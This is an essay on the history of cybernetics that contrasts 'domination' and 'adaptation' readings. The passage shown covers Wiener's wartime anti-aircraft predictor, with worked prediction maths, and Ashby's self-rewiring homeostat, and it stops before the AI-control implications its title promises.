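# Cybernetics as domination or as adaptation: two histories and what they imply for controlling AI

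## What cybernetics was and why it has two histories

Cybernetics was the mid-twentieth-century study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek for a steersman and set out the programme in *Cybernetics* (1948), which treated control and communication "in the animal and the machine" as a single subject. The field drew in engineers, psychiatrists, anthropologists and managers, flourished into the 1960s, and had largely disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Historians have disagreed ever since about what kind of science it was. Some describe a science of command, military in origin and administrative in use. Others, led by the sociologist and historian of science Andrew Pickering, find in its British branch a way of living with things that nobody can fully know or master. Both accounts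 rest on the same few engineering ideas.

### Feedback, loops and black boxes

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and someone opens a window, cooling the room to 18°C. The thermostat's sensor registers the fall and switches on the boiler, which runs until the room is warm again. This is an example of feedback, the return of information about an action's result, used to adjust the next action. The boiler changes the temperature, and the temperature determines whether the boiler keeps running. The thermostat is the regulator, the part of a system that acts to keep a chosen quantity within limits. The open window is a disturbance, which is anything that tends to push that quantity outside those limits. The thermostat responds only to the gap between the actual and set temperatures, not to the window itself. It therefore works equally well on a cold night, but it can act only after the temperature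 has changed.

Engineers call this a closed loop, because cause and effect run from the boiler to the air to the sensor and back to the boiler. An open loop lacks the return path. A heater on a timer, for example, runs for an hour each morning whether the room is cold or hot. The American brain scientist Warren McCulloch, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, held that information travels around a closed loop and that energy is irrelevant. The logic of the thermostat is the same whether the boiler burns gas or coal.

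Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, made much the same distinction between "feed-back" and "non-feed-back" behaviour. Their example of the latter is a snake striking at a frog, too fast for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles and correct the movement. They used "feed-back" only for negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal governs the action, and the action tends to close the gap. In positive feedback, the returned signal adds to the input, as in some amplifiers. They thought the old philosophical word "teleological" should refer to behaviour under negative feedback, whether that of a cat or a target-seeking torpedo.

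Negative feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a controller that can both heat and cool corrects by *k* times the current error *e* at each step. The next error is then (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With *k* = 2.5, the controller overcorrects, and the same 4 degrees becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure in a machine tracking a moving light, which overshoots, turns back too far and swings more and more widely until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage from disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients bring a glass of water to their mouth, their hand shakes increasingly hard. The similarity led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in the nerves.

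They offered that as a guess based on outward resemblance, but the habit of reasoning behind it lasted. Governors on steam engines had used negative feedback since the nineteenth century. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new step was to generalise the picture as far as possible, across machines, animals and people.

This comparison works only if one ignores what the machine and the patient are made of. A system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs is called a black box. In an interview, *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the Harvard historian of science Peter Galison traces the term to wartime radar work, where an engineer could rely on a sealed circuit without knowing how it was laid out. The 1943 paper turned this into a method by studying how output relates to input and setting aside internal structure.

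The two histories of cybernetics divide roughly over two attitudes to a black box. The first is that of someone who finds a regular link between the box's inputs and outputs, and can then predict the box, and so exploit or defeat it, without understanding it. The second is that of someone who has to live with the box and suspects they will never see inside it, so they can only act on it, watch what happens and act again.

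### From 1940 to the 1970s

The field has two beginnings. In 1940 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a theory of how a physical mechanism could adapt. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* counts it as the first paper to bring the central concepts together. That September, as Germany bombed Britain, Wiener volunteered for American war research. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device never worked well, but the project led to the 1943 paper, which they wrote with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In the same year McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a logical model of networks of nerve cells.

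This American group, joined by the mathematician and computer designer John von Neumann, formed a Teleological Society in January 1945. From March 1946 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten conferences, chaired by McCulloch, at which mathematicians and engineers argued with anthropologists such as Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* dates the last conference to 1953, while Asaro dates it to 1952. A debate over whether the brain is digital turned into a quarrel over what "digital" meant. Meanwhile, Wiener's book had become an unlikely best seller.

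The British were keener on building machines. Ashby's homeostat changed its own circuits at random until it settled into balance. Asaro dates it to 1947, but Pickering (2006) writes in *The Science of the Unknowable* that Ashby built it in his spare time in 1948. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built his "tortoises", small robots that steered towards lights, in 1948 and 1949. In 1949 the physiologist John Bates, who had studied gun targeting for the British military, founded the Ratio Club, a monthly discussion group that included Ashby, Walter and the mathematician Alan Turing.

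Two younger men applied cybernetics to other fields. Stafford Beer, who worked in steel, publishing and consulting in the 1950s and 1960s, developed it into a theory of management. Gordon Pask built machines for music, theatre and art, starting in the early 1950s with Musicolour, which turned a musician's improvisation into a changing light show.

A history that contrasts British with American cybernetics separates people who knew each other and read each other's work. McCulloch was a guest at the Ratio Club's first meeting, and many of the club's members visited the Macy conferences. Ashby, Beer and Pask all spent time at the Biological Computer Laboratory, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster established at the University of Illinois in 1958 and which lasted until 1974.

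Beer's largest project, for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, ended with the military coup of 1973. The field was already fragmenting by then. Asaro writes that it dissolved during the 1970s into artificial intelligence, robotics, communications theory and a dozen other specialities. In the Los Angeles Review of Books account, Kline attributes the decline partly to the field's success, because "feedback" and "information" had become everyday words. Its association with science fiction and the counterculture also put scholars off.

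The statistician Cosma Shalizi was harsher in a notebook entry, *Cybernetics* (1996). Shalizi argued that communication and control turn out, on close inspection, to work differently in animals, machines and societies, and that what they share is very general and has long been widely known. In 2021 Shalizi added that this had been too optimistic about how well the other sciences had absorbed the lesson. Whichever explanation is right, hardly any departments survived with the authority to say what cybernetics had essentially been, so historians were left to decide.

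### The domination reading and the adaptation reading

On the domination reading, the purpose of cybernetics was control. It began with gunnery, where Wiener treated the enemy pilot as a self-correcting mechanism to predict and shoot down, and Galison argues that this picture of the enemy soon became a picture of everyone. Cybernetics describes people by their inputs and outputs, so what they think or want counts only so far as it shows in behaviour that someone can measure and adjust. Feedback lets an administrator keep control without foreseeing everything or issuing every order. Hui would like to rescue the field from this verdict, but *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024) describes a new technocracy flexible enough to welcome irregularity, and calls China's one-child policy an implicit application of cybernetics. The French collective Tiqqun warned of police states and surveillance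 societies in *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001). When the philosopher Martin Heidegger was asked in a 1966 interview what came after the end of philosophy, he answered "cybernetics". On Hui's account, this meant that the new science had completed Western metaphysics, which had been heading towards it since Plato.

On the adaptation reading, critics have misunderstood what cybernetics meant by "control". Pickering, the main proponent of this reading, starts from Beer's claim in 1959 that some systems, among them the brain, the firm and the economy, are "exceedingly complex" and can still surprise us however much data we gather. Nobody can simply command such a system. One can act on it, see how it responds, adjust, and accept being changed in the process, which Pask called conversation. Walter's tortoises got around a room without a map of it. Beer designed organisations in which managers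 and planners could each veto the other's proposals until they reached one both could accept, rather than passing orders down as a conventional firm would. The publisher's summary of Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) presents this history as a model of open-ended experiment, in stark opposition to the modern urge to dominate nature and other people. *Cybernetics in Action*, a review of the book, quotes Pickering's conviction that grasping this other way of being in the world "can make a difference in how we go on".

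Each side concedes more than these summaries suggest. In a chapter of Hui's volume, Pickering grants that suspicion of control is fair in Wiener's case, because Wiener's cybernetics grew out of devices like the thermostat, which hold a quantity fixed regardless of conditions. When Najafi asked Galison how easily the field could leave the enemy behind, Galison replied that the wartime experience went very deep, but acknowledged that Bateson had put feedback to other uses in studying society. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which cyberneticians were typical.

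The domination history is also the more established of the two. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?* calls the account of military engineering growing into technocracy the "standard story", and introduces Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan's *Code* (2023) as another attempt to correct it. Pickering also challenges this account.

### Three questions in one dispute

The rest of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what cyberneticians built, who paid for it, and what picture of the world it implies. Philosophers call such a picture an ontology, an account of what kinds of things exist.

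The funding of cybernetics shows who wanted the work done, or at least tolerated it, but not what the machines could do or whether the theorems about feedback were true. A defence research grant paid for Wiener's predictor, a private foundation paid for the Macy conferences, and Ashby built the homeostat in his own time. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the CIA organised the American Society for Cybernetics, partly in response to Soviet enthusiasm for the subject.

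The machines can also be interpreted as supporting different pictures of the world. Asaro sees in the homeostat a goal-directed search of the kind that later became central to artificial intelligence. Pickering sees it as an emblem of an unknowable world and contrasts it with the reasoning brain of early AI. They agree about the relays and the random switching, but disagree about whether to describe the machine by the goal it reaches or by its lack of information along the way.

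Agreeing on what cybernetics was would not settle its politics. Hui observes that it could serve socialist, communist or "anarcho-neoliberal" management, and that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek found in it the best description of how markets work. So we can't infer the nature of cybernetics just from who funded Wiener, or a gentler way of treating people just from Ashby's circuits. Evidence about the particular case may support either inference.

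Historians on both sides claim some of the cases that follow, and the others are awkward for one side. Both sides claim Ashby's homeostat and Beer's work in Chile, which critics called technocratic and Pickering describes as an attempt to spread power through the whole organisation. Wiener's predictor is the central example for the domination reading, but it failed as a weapon. Anyone who presents British cybernetics as renouncing mastery has to account for the mental hospitals where Ashby and others worked and for the sponsors of Pask's machines.

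## Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener had no plan for a gun predictor when he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940. In November he proposed a way to improve the design of servomechanisms, the feedback-driven motors that turn a gun or a rudder to a chosen position. In *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), the historian of technology David Mindell finds no mention of prediction in Wiener's correspondence before late 1940. But on 1 December that year, the fire-control section of the National Defense Research Committee gave Wiener a contract for a general mathematical theory of prediction. He hired Bigelow, who had worked at Sperry Gyroscope and IBM, to help turn the theory into circuits.

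A heavy anti-aircraft shell took about 20 seconds to reach a high bomber, and a bomber at 250 miles an hour covers about 1.4 miles in that time, so the gunners had to aim well ahead of it. The predictors already in service extrapolated a straight line. They multiplied the aircraft's velocity by the shell's flight time and added the result to its present position, so any error in the velocity grew with the flight time. If the crew overestimated the speed by 5 yards a second, the shell burst 100 yards too far ahead, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only if it was within 40 yards of the aircraft. Pilots also cannot hold a perfectly straight line in moving air, and the people tracking the aircraft add errors of their own.

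Wiener first looked for a circuit that came as close as possible to pure anticipation, and simulated it on MIT's differential analyser, a mechanical computer. It predicted straight stretches of flight well but overshot enormously at every corner. Versions that overshot less also predicted less. The controller with *k* = 2.5 has the same problem, because a circuit that reacts strongly to real changes also reacts strongly to meaningless ones. According to Mindell, Wiener compared this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He gave up on perfect anticipation and looked for the best compromise, so he first had to define "best".

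### Choosing the weights

A gunner wants as many hits as possible. In his final report, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), Wiener explained that he could not maximise hits directly because counts of hits do not suit calculus. He instead minimised the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions over time. He knew this was a poor substitute. It penalises large misses most heavily, although a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as wasted as one that bursts a mile away. It also rewards a predictor for cutting an error from 20 yards to 15, even though 20 yards was already a hit.

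Wiener's method predicts a future position as a weighted sum of recent ones, so the task is to choose the weights. They depend on the autocorrelation of the series, which measures how closely each value resembles the value a given number of steps later. The autocorrelation is the average of the products of each value and that later one.

Suppose an aircraft wanders to the left and right of its course with a mean squared deviation of 100 square yards. Suppose also that the autocorrelation, scaled so that 1 means perfect agreement, is 0.8 at one step and 0.46 at two. We want to predict the next deviation as *a* times the present one plus *b* times the one before. The mean squared error is then

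100 × (1 + *a*² + *b*² − 1.6*a* − 0.92*b* + 1.6*ab*).

At the minimum, a small change in either weight makes no difference, which gives two equations:

*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.8

0.8*a* + *b* = 0.46

The solution is *a* = 1.2 and *b* = −0.5. If the aircraft is now 10 yards to the right and was 6 yards to the right one step ago, the best prediction is 1.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 9 yards. A straight line through the same two points gives 14. Over a long run, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 5.2 yards for the weighted rule and 7.2 for the straight line. The weighted rule is more accurate because this aircraft tends to drift back towards its course.

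The advantage shrinks for predictions further ahead. If the series keeps following the same rule, with a fresh random push at each step, the best prediction three steps ahead has a typical error of 9.5 yards, compared with 10 yards for simply assuming that the aircraft will be on course.

Wiener's calculation had the same form with more terms. Using the second-by-second changes in position, he solved for 11 weights, covering the past 10 seconds, to predict 20 seconds ahead. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had found essentially the same method a little earlier, without Wiener's knowledge. The method works only if the correlations in one stretch of flight resemble those in the next. Wiener called this resemblance a question of fact, which mathematics could not settle.

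### Two flights at Camp Davis

Bigelow built an apparatus to test the theory indoors. A spot of light moved across a wall, and an operator chased it with a second spot. The operator's control set the second spot's speed rather than its position and gave the hand misleading sensations. Wiener and Bigelow made the task too hard for anyone to do accurately, because this kept the operator's behaviour statistically steady. A circuit they had tuned on earlier runs could then predict the movement to a significant degree.

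Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project, recalled the feeling of "having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge of the fire-control section, wondered whether the predictor was a useful miracle or a useless one. His section wanted to know how real aircraft behaved, so Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases. They had prepared so little that Weaver called the episode "innocents abroad".

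The Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis, North Carolina, supplied the records of two flights, courses 303 and 304. Wiener compared his weights with a much simpler rule, which drew a line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier to its current position and extended it by 20 seconds. On course 303, from which he had computed the weights, his prediction was closer 67% of the time but scored only 43 hits to the simple rule's 41. On course 304, with the same weights, it scored 48 hits to the simple rule's 53. His prediction had a lower mean squared error on both courses, which was the quantity he had chosen to minimise, but this did not produce the hits he wanted.

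In January 1943 Wiener tried again. He started from a straight-line method associated with Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, and used the statistics of both flights to correct its errors across the line of flight.

| Method | Hits on course 303 | Hits on course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| Straight line from a point 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Straight line with Wiener's statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

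Wiener had tuned the correction on the same flights he tested it on, and it still scored only 72 hits to the ten-second rule's 77. Two flights are weak evidence, and he wrote that a proper design would need tens of them and probably hundreds. But he was fairly sure the main cause was that an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing course in 20 seconds, whether or not the pilot means it to. He thought prediction was not worth attempting against deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more, and he advised the army to concentrate on equipment that was quick to make and simple to use.

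The project ended that month. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* gives the obvious reason, that the work was not practical enough. Mindell suspects there were other reasons, since Wiener's two contracts together cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of the fire-control budget, and Weaver continued to admire the ideas. After the war, engineers based methods for extracting signals from noise on the theory, many of them for weapons.

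The guns that successfully defended London against the V-1 flying bomb in 1944 used a different predictor, Bell Laboratories' M-9 director, along with a new radar and shells that detonated near a target. The guns' share of the bombs shot down rose from 22% to 55% after the batteries moved to the coast in mid-July. According to Mindell, Bell's engineers had designed the M-9 well before Wiener produced his result. It worked best against aircraft that flew straight and level. German bomber crews soon learned not to fly that way, but the V-1, which had no pilot, did.

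### From the enemy pilot to everyone

Galison argued in a 1994 article, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, that the predictor mattered because of the picture of human beings that Wiener drew from it. His argument starts with the gun crew, who could not talk to the pilot overhead and had only his speed, height and turns to go on. In their later interview, Najafi and Galison contrast this enemy with the Japanese soldier, whom Allied propaganda portrayed as subhuman, and with the invisible inhabitant of a city being bombed. Wiener's enemy was calculating, active and fused with his machine. The predictor's designer treated pilot and aircraft as one servomechanism, so if the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, he did not care whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or the wind.

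Wiener then applied the same analysis to his own side. An Allied gunner takes time to react and the gun takes time to turn, so a prediction of when the shell will arrive must include both delays. An engineer could ask the gunner what he was thinking, but the calculation would not use his answer. *Pragmatism at War* (Galison, 2001) describes the "we" and the "them" as entering a similar regime of calculation.

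The last step extended the analysis from gunners and pilots to people in general. Wiener's 1943 paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow had already defined purpose by outward behaviour. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring asked whether other mental abilities could be treated the same way, and Wiener accepted a list of 14 abilities to reduce to circuits. By 1950 he wrote that "as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines". Galison concludes that the wartime relation to an enemy survived in peacetime cybernetics, and that we cannot understand what cybernetic devices mean without tracing them back to the pilot.

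In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition of purpose, which required only that a thing's behaviour could be interpreted as directed at some final condition. He objected that a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve would meet this test, as would a brick that falls and kills a passer-by. In reply, Wiener and a colleague were willing to call a crooked roulette wheel purposeful, but they distinguished this passive wheel from a guided torpedo, which actively corrects its course. Their distinction relies on feedback, whereas the original definition had relied on the observer's interpretation.

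Wiener's reports also fit parts of Galison's story badly. Galison describes a machine that began each run with no data, learned one pilot's habits and could not apply them to another pilot. But in the Camp Davis tests, Wiener computed his weights from the record of one flight and applied them to another, because he thought a method was worth building only if it transferred to new courses. The courses were also roughly straight flights at an American base, not enemy flights, and Wiener was trying to predict how a pilot who intends to fly straight wanders.

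*Abstract Materialism* (Packer and Galison, 2016) reports that the device predicted with "uncanny precision" over two seconds, and Galison thinks this was enough to persuade Wiener that intention was nothing more than a relation between inputs and outputs. But over two seconds, the momentum of an aircraft or the lag of a clumsy control accounts for much of what happens next. The predictor failed over 20 seconds, when the pilot has time to decide something. Wiener may have believed that he had reproduced human intention, and such an idea can spread even from a failed machine, but his own figures did not support it.

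### Two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. The Manichaean devil is named after the Manichaeans, who believed that evil was an active power at war with good. It wants to win, so it bluffs, and it changes its strategy if it notices that its opponent has begun to understand it. The Augustinian devil is named after Augustine, who saw evil as only an incompleteness in the world. It may be very hard to understand, but it does not cheat. Bomber pilots may well change how they weave once a gunner has worked out the pattern, whereas storms do not change because a meteorologist has worked out how they form.

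A predictor of Wiener's kind is suited to the Augustinian devil, because its weights work only while the correlations stay the same. The officials who introduced his 1942 report saw that if gunners became deadly against straight flight, enemy pilots would have to stop flying straight. That change would remove the regularity the predictor depended on.

Although Wiener counted nature as Augustinian, he described the scientist as playing a game against "the arch-enemy, disorganization", in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes. Galison has such language in mind when he groups cybernetics with game theory and operations research, the mathematical study of military operations, as the "manichean sciences". He argues that Wiener always came back to a struggle against an opponent, even when the opponent was only nature.

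The historian Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, also noticed the heroic language of conflict. But he thought that Wiener's attention to feedback and the environment had led him from the old ambition of conquering nature towards collaborating with it. Heims's reading suits the Augustinian devil better, because disorder can't be deceived or frightened into surrender, and people have to keep correcting for it as a steersman corrects for a current.

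### Feedback before Wiener

Mindell criticises Galison's history mainly for centring on Wiener, as Wiener's own account does. Engineers at the US Navy, Sperry, Bell Laboratories and MIT had been developing feedback devices since the First World War. Harold Black, Harry Nyquist, Bode and Harold Hazen had published on feedback theory before 1940. Wiener cited none of them in his writing on cybernetics and instead traced the subject to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors.

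The idea of a person as part of a feedback loop did not originate with Wiener either. Hazen wrote to Weaver in May 1941 that engineers should know as much as possible about "the human being as a servo". According to Mindell, Wiener first mentioned the idea about a year later. In May 1942 E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed the man at the telescope as part of a negative feedback circuit in which his eye and brain detect an error, his muscles amplify it, and the handwheel moves the telescope to reduce it. Psychologists at Harvard, Tufts and elsewhere soon began testing operators for the same committee, using methods that included loud noises, electric shocks and drugs.

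This evidence undermines the order of events in Galison's argument. Hazen and Ferrell began with their own side's operators, whom they could examine, so engineers did not need a picture of the enemy before they could describe themselves as mechanisms. But Hazen and Ferrell were still working on guns, so in Mindell's account the idea came from military work, though not from Wiener's.

Feedback thinking also had sources outside the military. Mindell draws on the historian Otto Mayr, who linked self-regulation in eighteenth-century Britain with liberal politics and Adam Smith's account of supply and demand. Mayr saw the clock as the symbol of authoritarian order, in which control passes from the centre to the parts without feedback. The physiologist Walter Cannon described the body's self-regulation in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) and was working with Wiener and Rosenblueth by 1942.

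Mindell also gives a more practical reason for Wiener's turn to living things. Once his contract had ended, Wiener had no part in the secret engineering work, while physiologists were free to talk and publish. He had begun the biological work before then, so this cannot be the whole explanation, but it suggests that cybernetics was broad partly because Wiener was excluded from military research.

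### Wiener's refusal and the military's systems

Wiener had few scruples about weapons during the war. Mindell found that he had proposed filling anti-aircraft shells with flammable gas and setting fire to forests and grain crops. He changed his mind after Hiroshima. When a researcher working on guided missiles asked for a copy of the wartime paper on prediction, Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, "A Scientist Rebels". The researcher could apply to the government, which owned the paper, but Wiener wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act.

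Heims writes that Wiener openly refused further military work and avoided government and corporate money that might compromise his independence. Wiener remained a professor at MIT, which was deeply involved in military research, and Mindell records that he did some piecemeal military consulting into the early 1950s.

Wiener's conscience could not determine what other people did with cybernetics, and he knew it. In *Cybernetics* he saw only "a very slight hope" that the benefits of better understanding would outweigh the field's contribution to the concentration of power. His political use of feedback is better evidence against the domination reading. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* he attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and said that fascists and "Strong Men in Business" admired them. Such an organisation is an open loop in engineering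 terms, so Wiener was using feedback, the central idea of cybernetics, to criticise top-down command a decade before his 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

A commander can also use reports from below to command better, and the American military built systems that did this on a large scale. In the 1950s the US Air Force developed SAGE, a network of radars and computers for air defence. A War on the Rocks review of a book by Thomas Rid, a scholar of war studies, calls SAGE's control room "a quintessential artifact of cybernetics". Each console had a built-in cigarette lighter and ashtray, because the system depended on operators staying alert for hours. Mindell traces the command systems of the nuclear age to several wartime engineers, including Wiener, by different routes. SAGE is therefore evidence that feedback suited military command, but not that Wiener's predictor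 led to such systems.

Galison sees a closer parallel in the drone attacks known as signature strikes. The people who choose the targets go by observed behaviour, such as a group of men walking together in a certain area with a particular phone, and may not know anyone's name. Like the gun crew, they treat a person as a black box. But the gun crew could assume that a bomber over London was hostile, whereas in a signature strike the behaviour is also the evidence that the person is an enemy. Galison does not conclude from such cases that war drives all technology. In the same conversation with Packer, he says collaboration plays as large a part as conflict in his own histories of science.

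## Ashby's homeostat

Wiener computed his predictor's weights from past flights, and the predictor could not change them when an aircraft flew differently. Ashby, who was trying to explain how brains learn, built a machine that replaced its own settings when they stopped working. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gave the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, spit at it or almost walk into it, but it later learns to stay where it is warm without getting burnt. Its genes cannot specify the right place for every fire, so something in its brain must change. Ashby wanted to know why such changes are usually for the better if the brain is only a machine.

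Ashby was working at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital near Gloucester. His daughter Jill writes in *Biography* that he and an assistant built the homeostat over about three months, in time left over from research on enzymes. His journal records that it first worked on 16 March 1948: "After all the trouble, it works."

### Magnets, water troughs and switches

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough put a voltage across the water, so the voltage at the wire depended on the magnet's position. A vacuum tube turned this voltage into an output current. The current was zero when the magnet was centered and grew as the magnet swung away. Its direction depended on whether the magnet had swung left or right.

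Each unit sent its current to the other three and back to itself. The incoming currents ran through coils that pushed that unit's magnet one way or the other. Before reaching its coil, each current passed through a switch that could reverse its direction and a control that set how much got through. Each of the four units had four inputs, with two controls on each, so the machine had 32 settings. Some combinations made the magnets return to the centre after a push, while others made even a small push grow.

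An operator could choose these settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch in each unit. The switch came from surplus RAF equipment and had 25 positions, each supplying different values that Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. A relay moved the switch only when the unit's output current exceeded a limit, which happened when the magnet was about 45° from the centre. The switch then moved every two or three seconds until the current no longer exceeded the limit.

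Four switches with 25 positions each have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Trying them all one at a time would take between nine days and two weeks, but the machine stopped at the first one that worked. The numbers Ashby wired into the machine were random only in the sense that they had nothing to do with the problem. Once they were in place, the machine would always do the same thing from the same starting state.

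### The fast loop and the slow loop

Suppose a single unit feeds its current back to itself and, to simplify, each step multiplies the magnet's deviation by 1 − *k*, as with the heating and cooling controller. With *k* = 0.5, a deviation of 10° halves at each step. This negative feedback is the fast loop, and the stepping switch does not move.

If someone reverses a connection, so that *k* becomes −0.5, the same 10° push grows to 15°, 22.5°, 33.8° and 50.6°. Once the magnet passes 45°, the relay closes and the slow loop starts. The switch moves to a new position, which might give *k* = −0.2. The magnet still moves outwards, so the switch moves again. If the next value is 0.6, each step cuts the deviation to 40% of what it was. The magnet comes back inside the limit, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is, leaving the fast loop working again with new settings.

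Ashby recorded a run much like this. He reversed a connection on a single unit, and the first new position of the switch happened to work. When he reversed it again, the switch went through three useless positions and stopped at the fourth. The machine interests Pickering so much because it could not work out what had gone wrong.

Ashby used the term ultrastability for a system's ability to change its own internal settings until it becomes stable again. He compared it with an automatic pilot, which corrects a roll by moving the flaps on the wings. If a mechanic connects the flaps backwards, the automatic pilot keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until the roll reached the limit. It would then try other connections, and would level the plane if it found a good one in time.

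Ashby also tested the machine on a complication he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because its new settings were stable only with the fibre in place. This is good evidence that a machine can adapt to something its designer did not foresee. Ashby estimated that an ordinary system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one has to specify only about six general features.

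### Who sets the limits

An essential variable is a quantity, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the system to survive. Ashby thought an animal's genes determine which variables are essential. In the homeostat, the magnets' positions stood for the essential variables, and Ashby chose the limits. The machine could change how it stayed within these limits but not the limits themselves.

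He also showed how someone could change such a machine's goal from outside. Suppose an ultrastable machine changes its settings whenever its input leaves the range 0 to 10. Its input comes from a sensor that measures a temperature *a* and sends the value 5*a* − 20. The input stays in range only while *a* is between 4 and 6, so the machine will end up with settings that keep the temperature near 5. If someone replaces the sensor with one that sends 5*a* + 5, the machine will keep the temperature near 0. Whoever controls the sensor can therefore change the machine's goal without changing its limits.

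In another experiment, Ashby trained the homeostat. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved in the same direction, he forced the third past its limit as a "punishment". After two punishments, the second magnet moved in the opposite direction, as he wanted, and continued to do so in later tests. So a machine can rewire itself while someone else decides what it must achieve. This makes the homeostat weaker evidence for the adaptation reading than the glass fibre experiment alone would suggest.

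Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, points out a problem with the idea of an essential variable. If the variable is essential, the organism should die when it goes out of bounds, and if the organism survives, it is unclear why the variable should be called essential. Ashby's book has a partial answer: the change must start before the variable reaches its fatal limit, much as pain usually comes before serious injury. Ashby cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, and whose mother had found her leaning against a hot stove.

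An early warning helps only if the danger builds up gradually. Ashby imagined a homeostat in which one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them out of place. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position. He pointed out that traps work on animals because they have the same weakness.

### Whether the homeostat learned

In December 1948 the *Daily Herald* put the homeostat on its front page under the headline "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's", which Pickering quotes. According to Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, Wiener called ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". Grey Walter was less respectful in *The Living Brain* (1953), where he named the machine *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, and compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep. The joke was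 fair, since the homeostat did nothing until someone pushed it, while Walter's tortoises explored a room.

Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, where Bigelow asked why finding a solution by random search should count as learning. He said that if you keep banging a box with a hole in the bottom, a ball bearing inside will eventually fall out. Walter Pitts replied that the homeostat was a bit better than that. Its new settings go on correcting further disturbances, whereas the ball's escape does not help it with anything later. Ashby answered that an animal behaves differently after it has learned something, and so did the homeostat.

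Others at the conference doubted that animals search at random, and Ashby said he knew of no other way they could search. In his book, he claims to prove that living things must be ultrastable, but the proof relies on a definition of trial and error in which each trial is different from the last but no better. An animal that used its failures to choose what to try next would not fit the definition.

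Ashby acknowledged other differences between the homeostat and a brain. It could not improve gradually, because each setting either worked or failed. It also had no memory of earlier solutions, whereas a child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. If the homeostat adapted to one environment and then to a second, it had to start over when it returned to the first.

He did find a way for one group of settings to serve two environments. He repeatedly reversed a connection, and the switch moved until it reached a position that was stable both ways. But this method soon becomes far too slow as environments are added. Suppose each new combination has a one in ten chance of suiting each environment, and the machine takes an average of one second to find one that suits a single environment. It will need an average of 100 seconds to find one that suits three, and about 3.2 billion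 centuries to find one that suits twenty.

### Keeping each success

Adding more units causes the same problem. Ashby explained it with the last digits of passing cars' number plates. Suppose you want to see the digits 0 to 9 in order. If ten cars in a row must show them, you will wait for 10 billion cars on average. If you can wait for a 0, keep it, then wait for a 1, and so on, you will need only about 100. (Ashby wrote "about fifty", but each digit takes ten cars on average.)

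He then considered a system with *N* parts, each with a probability *p* of becoming stable in any given second. With a thousand parts and *p* = ½, the average waiting times are as follows.

| How the parts become stable | Formula | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | *N*/*p* | 33 minutes |
| All independently, each keeping its success | 1/*p* for each part | 2 seconds for each part, about 11 for the slowest |

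Ashby printed 8 minutes and half a second for the last two, which do not follow from his formulas, but the mistake does not affect his argument. A homeostat with a thousand units would be in the first row, because every unit affects every other and a change in one can ruin a setting that suited the rest. Even running a million times faster, it would take 3 × 10²⁸⁵ centuries to settle.

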